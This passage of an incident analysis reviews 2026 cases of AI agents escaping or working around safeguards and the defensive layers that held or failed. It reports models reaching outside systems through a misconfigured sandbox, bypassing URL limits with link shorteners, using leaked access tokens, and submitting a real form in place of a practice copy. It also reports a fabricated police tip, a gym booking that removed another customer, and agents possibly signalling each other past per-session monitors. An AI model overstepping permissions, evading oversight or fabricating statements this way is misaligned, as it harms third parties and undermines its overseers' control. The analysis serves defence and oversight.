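The weak point was the test environment's shared infrastructure, and most sandboxes have some. The refund agent's container can reach only the policy engine's gateway, the model server and the log server. A flaw in any of the three could give the agent a way out, so the retailer has to secure them as carefully as the container. Agents could also pass messages to one another through any service that several of them can write to, and a monitor that scores one session at a time would probably miss this.

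OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident. In a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, it also says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. That change makes the models less likely to attempt an escape but doesn't strengthen the sandbox.

At Anthropic, the barrier was missing from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models had been told in their prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and nobody had verified the isolation. A program that tries to reach an outside address before each run, and cancels the run if it succeeds, would have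 caught the error.

The incidents were also hard to find. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first review used an AI agent to search for transcripts and covered about 141,000. The search missed a set that also had internet access, and in August a fourth incident, from January, turned up in that set. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The second search was thorough, but a Claude reviewer may accept some of the same bad arguments that a Claude agent makes.

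### Working around a restriction

In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases from a wider review. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judges that they had minimal real-world impact. It describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. Several of the examples in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* are relevant to particular layers.

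Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The instruction worked only if the model recognized the last step. An enforcement point that held every form submission wouldn't have depended on identifying the last page.

An unreleased research model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. After the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form instead. Separating test and live systems doesn't protect the live one if the agent can still reach it.

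The credential layer also has a gap, because a credential broker can't protect tokens that other people's websites hand out. In one incident, a local government's property map sent working access tokens to every visitor's browser, and Mythos 5 used them to query the map's server directly for public data that normally costs a fee.

Some of Anthropic's web-fetching tools limit the length of URLs, partly to block injection attacks, and several models got around the limit with link-shortening services. This fixed rule applied to the URL the model submitted, but the risk lay in the URL it led to.

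Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, it also moved some public evaluations offline or dropped them, and began fixing training environments that had rewarded models for getting around tool restrictions. In Anthropic's tests, new detection and blocking tools stopped every reported case. Because those cases were already known, the result is little evidence of how well the tools would stop a new workaround.

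### A false tip that nobody noticed for 72 days

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model submitted the form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

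The model submitted the form without breaking any explicit instruction. According to reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't expressly prohibit forms. A default-deny rule would have blocked the submission.

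Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine or ten days later. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* explains that Anthropic finished a technical check before contacting the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

Faster detection couldn't have stopped the tip, because a single submission did all the harm. But it would have let the police discard the tip before anyone acted on it, which could have mattered a great deal if the spam filter had let it through. A daily list of every form agents submit to outside sites would probably be short enough for a person to read. Anthropic has stopped the automated process that sent the tip.

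### The gym booking

The Australian gym case is the only one here that involved an ordinary user. On August 10, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published advice about it the next day. The assistant had achieved the user's goal in a way the user hadn't explicitly approved, and it couldn't reverse the removal.

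A relevance check alone would have passed both actions, since each helped get the user a place. An authorization check should have stopped the removal, because asking for a place in a class doesn't give an agent permission to take someone else's. The agent could have prepared the change and waited for the user to confirm it, which was the last point at which anyone could have prevented the loss.

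The gym's software seems to have relied on its booking page to keep people within the rules. The security company Aikido built a simulated gym to see whether the behavior would recur. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the agent bypassed the booking limit in nine of ten runs. In two runs it also canceled another user's reservation, because the server didn't check whether the agent was allowed to. A person using the booking page might never encounter that flaw, but an agent that sends requests directly to the server can hit it during an ordinary task.

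ASD repeats its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. It tells individuals to review what their agents do, especially when other people are involved, and tells organizations that run online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. The advice to organizations matters more for the other customer, who had no say in how someone else's agent was set up.

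### Why the cases don't give failure rates

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Even if the runs had been independent, a sample this small would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and they weren't independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The five models that did nothing wrong had only about nine runs each (44 in total), which is too few to rule out a failure rate of 25%.

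The rate also depends heavily on the situation. In the simulated scenarios, which began after several failed attempts at the task, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 60% of the time. When the researchers resumed the original run just before the attack, the model went ahead every time, unless the summary included an instruction not to. None of these figures applies to a support agent with its safeguards on.

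Nobody can calculate an incident rate for the police tip or the gym booking, because nobody knows how many forms agents submitted or how many classes they booked without trouble. Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts amount to about one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts there was probably no chance to break into anything. All four incidents came from one supplier's test environments.

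The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times and searches the transcripts, so it finds rare behavior that a company with one agent and no review would miss. Companies that disclose the most incidents may simply have the best monitoring.

In the table, F marks a finding or measure reported by an organization that was involved in the incident or studied it, and I marks an inference from the published facts.

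| Incident | Layer that held | Layer that failed or was absent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity test | Sandbox (F); human review by the project's maintainer (F) | Limits on outgoing traffic, absent (F); monitoring built for the test, absent (F); separate intent check, absent (I) | Finer network controls and real-time monitoring (F); downloads only, from listed sites (I) |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Monitoring of internal systems, but late (F) | Isolation (F) | Stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training (F); stricter protection of shared services (I) |
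| Anthropic's four cybersecurity cases | None (I) | Isolation, absent through misconfiguration (F); first search of transcripts (F) | Much wider search (F); a connection test before each run (I) |
| Anthropic's workarounds | None on Anthropic's side (I) | Instructions in place of fixed rules (I); limits on the web-fetching tool (F) | Live internet access suspended, and new blocking tools (F) |
| False police tip | The police website's spam filter (F) | Rule on submitting forms, absent (F); monitoring, 72 days late (F) | Test process stopped (F); daily review of outside submissions (I) |
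| Gym booking | None (I) | User's approval, absent (F); the server's permission check, absent in Aikido's re-creation (F) and probably at the real gym (I) | Human review of agents' actions and proper authentication, as ASD advises (F); a confirmation step before any change that affects another customer (I) |
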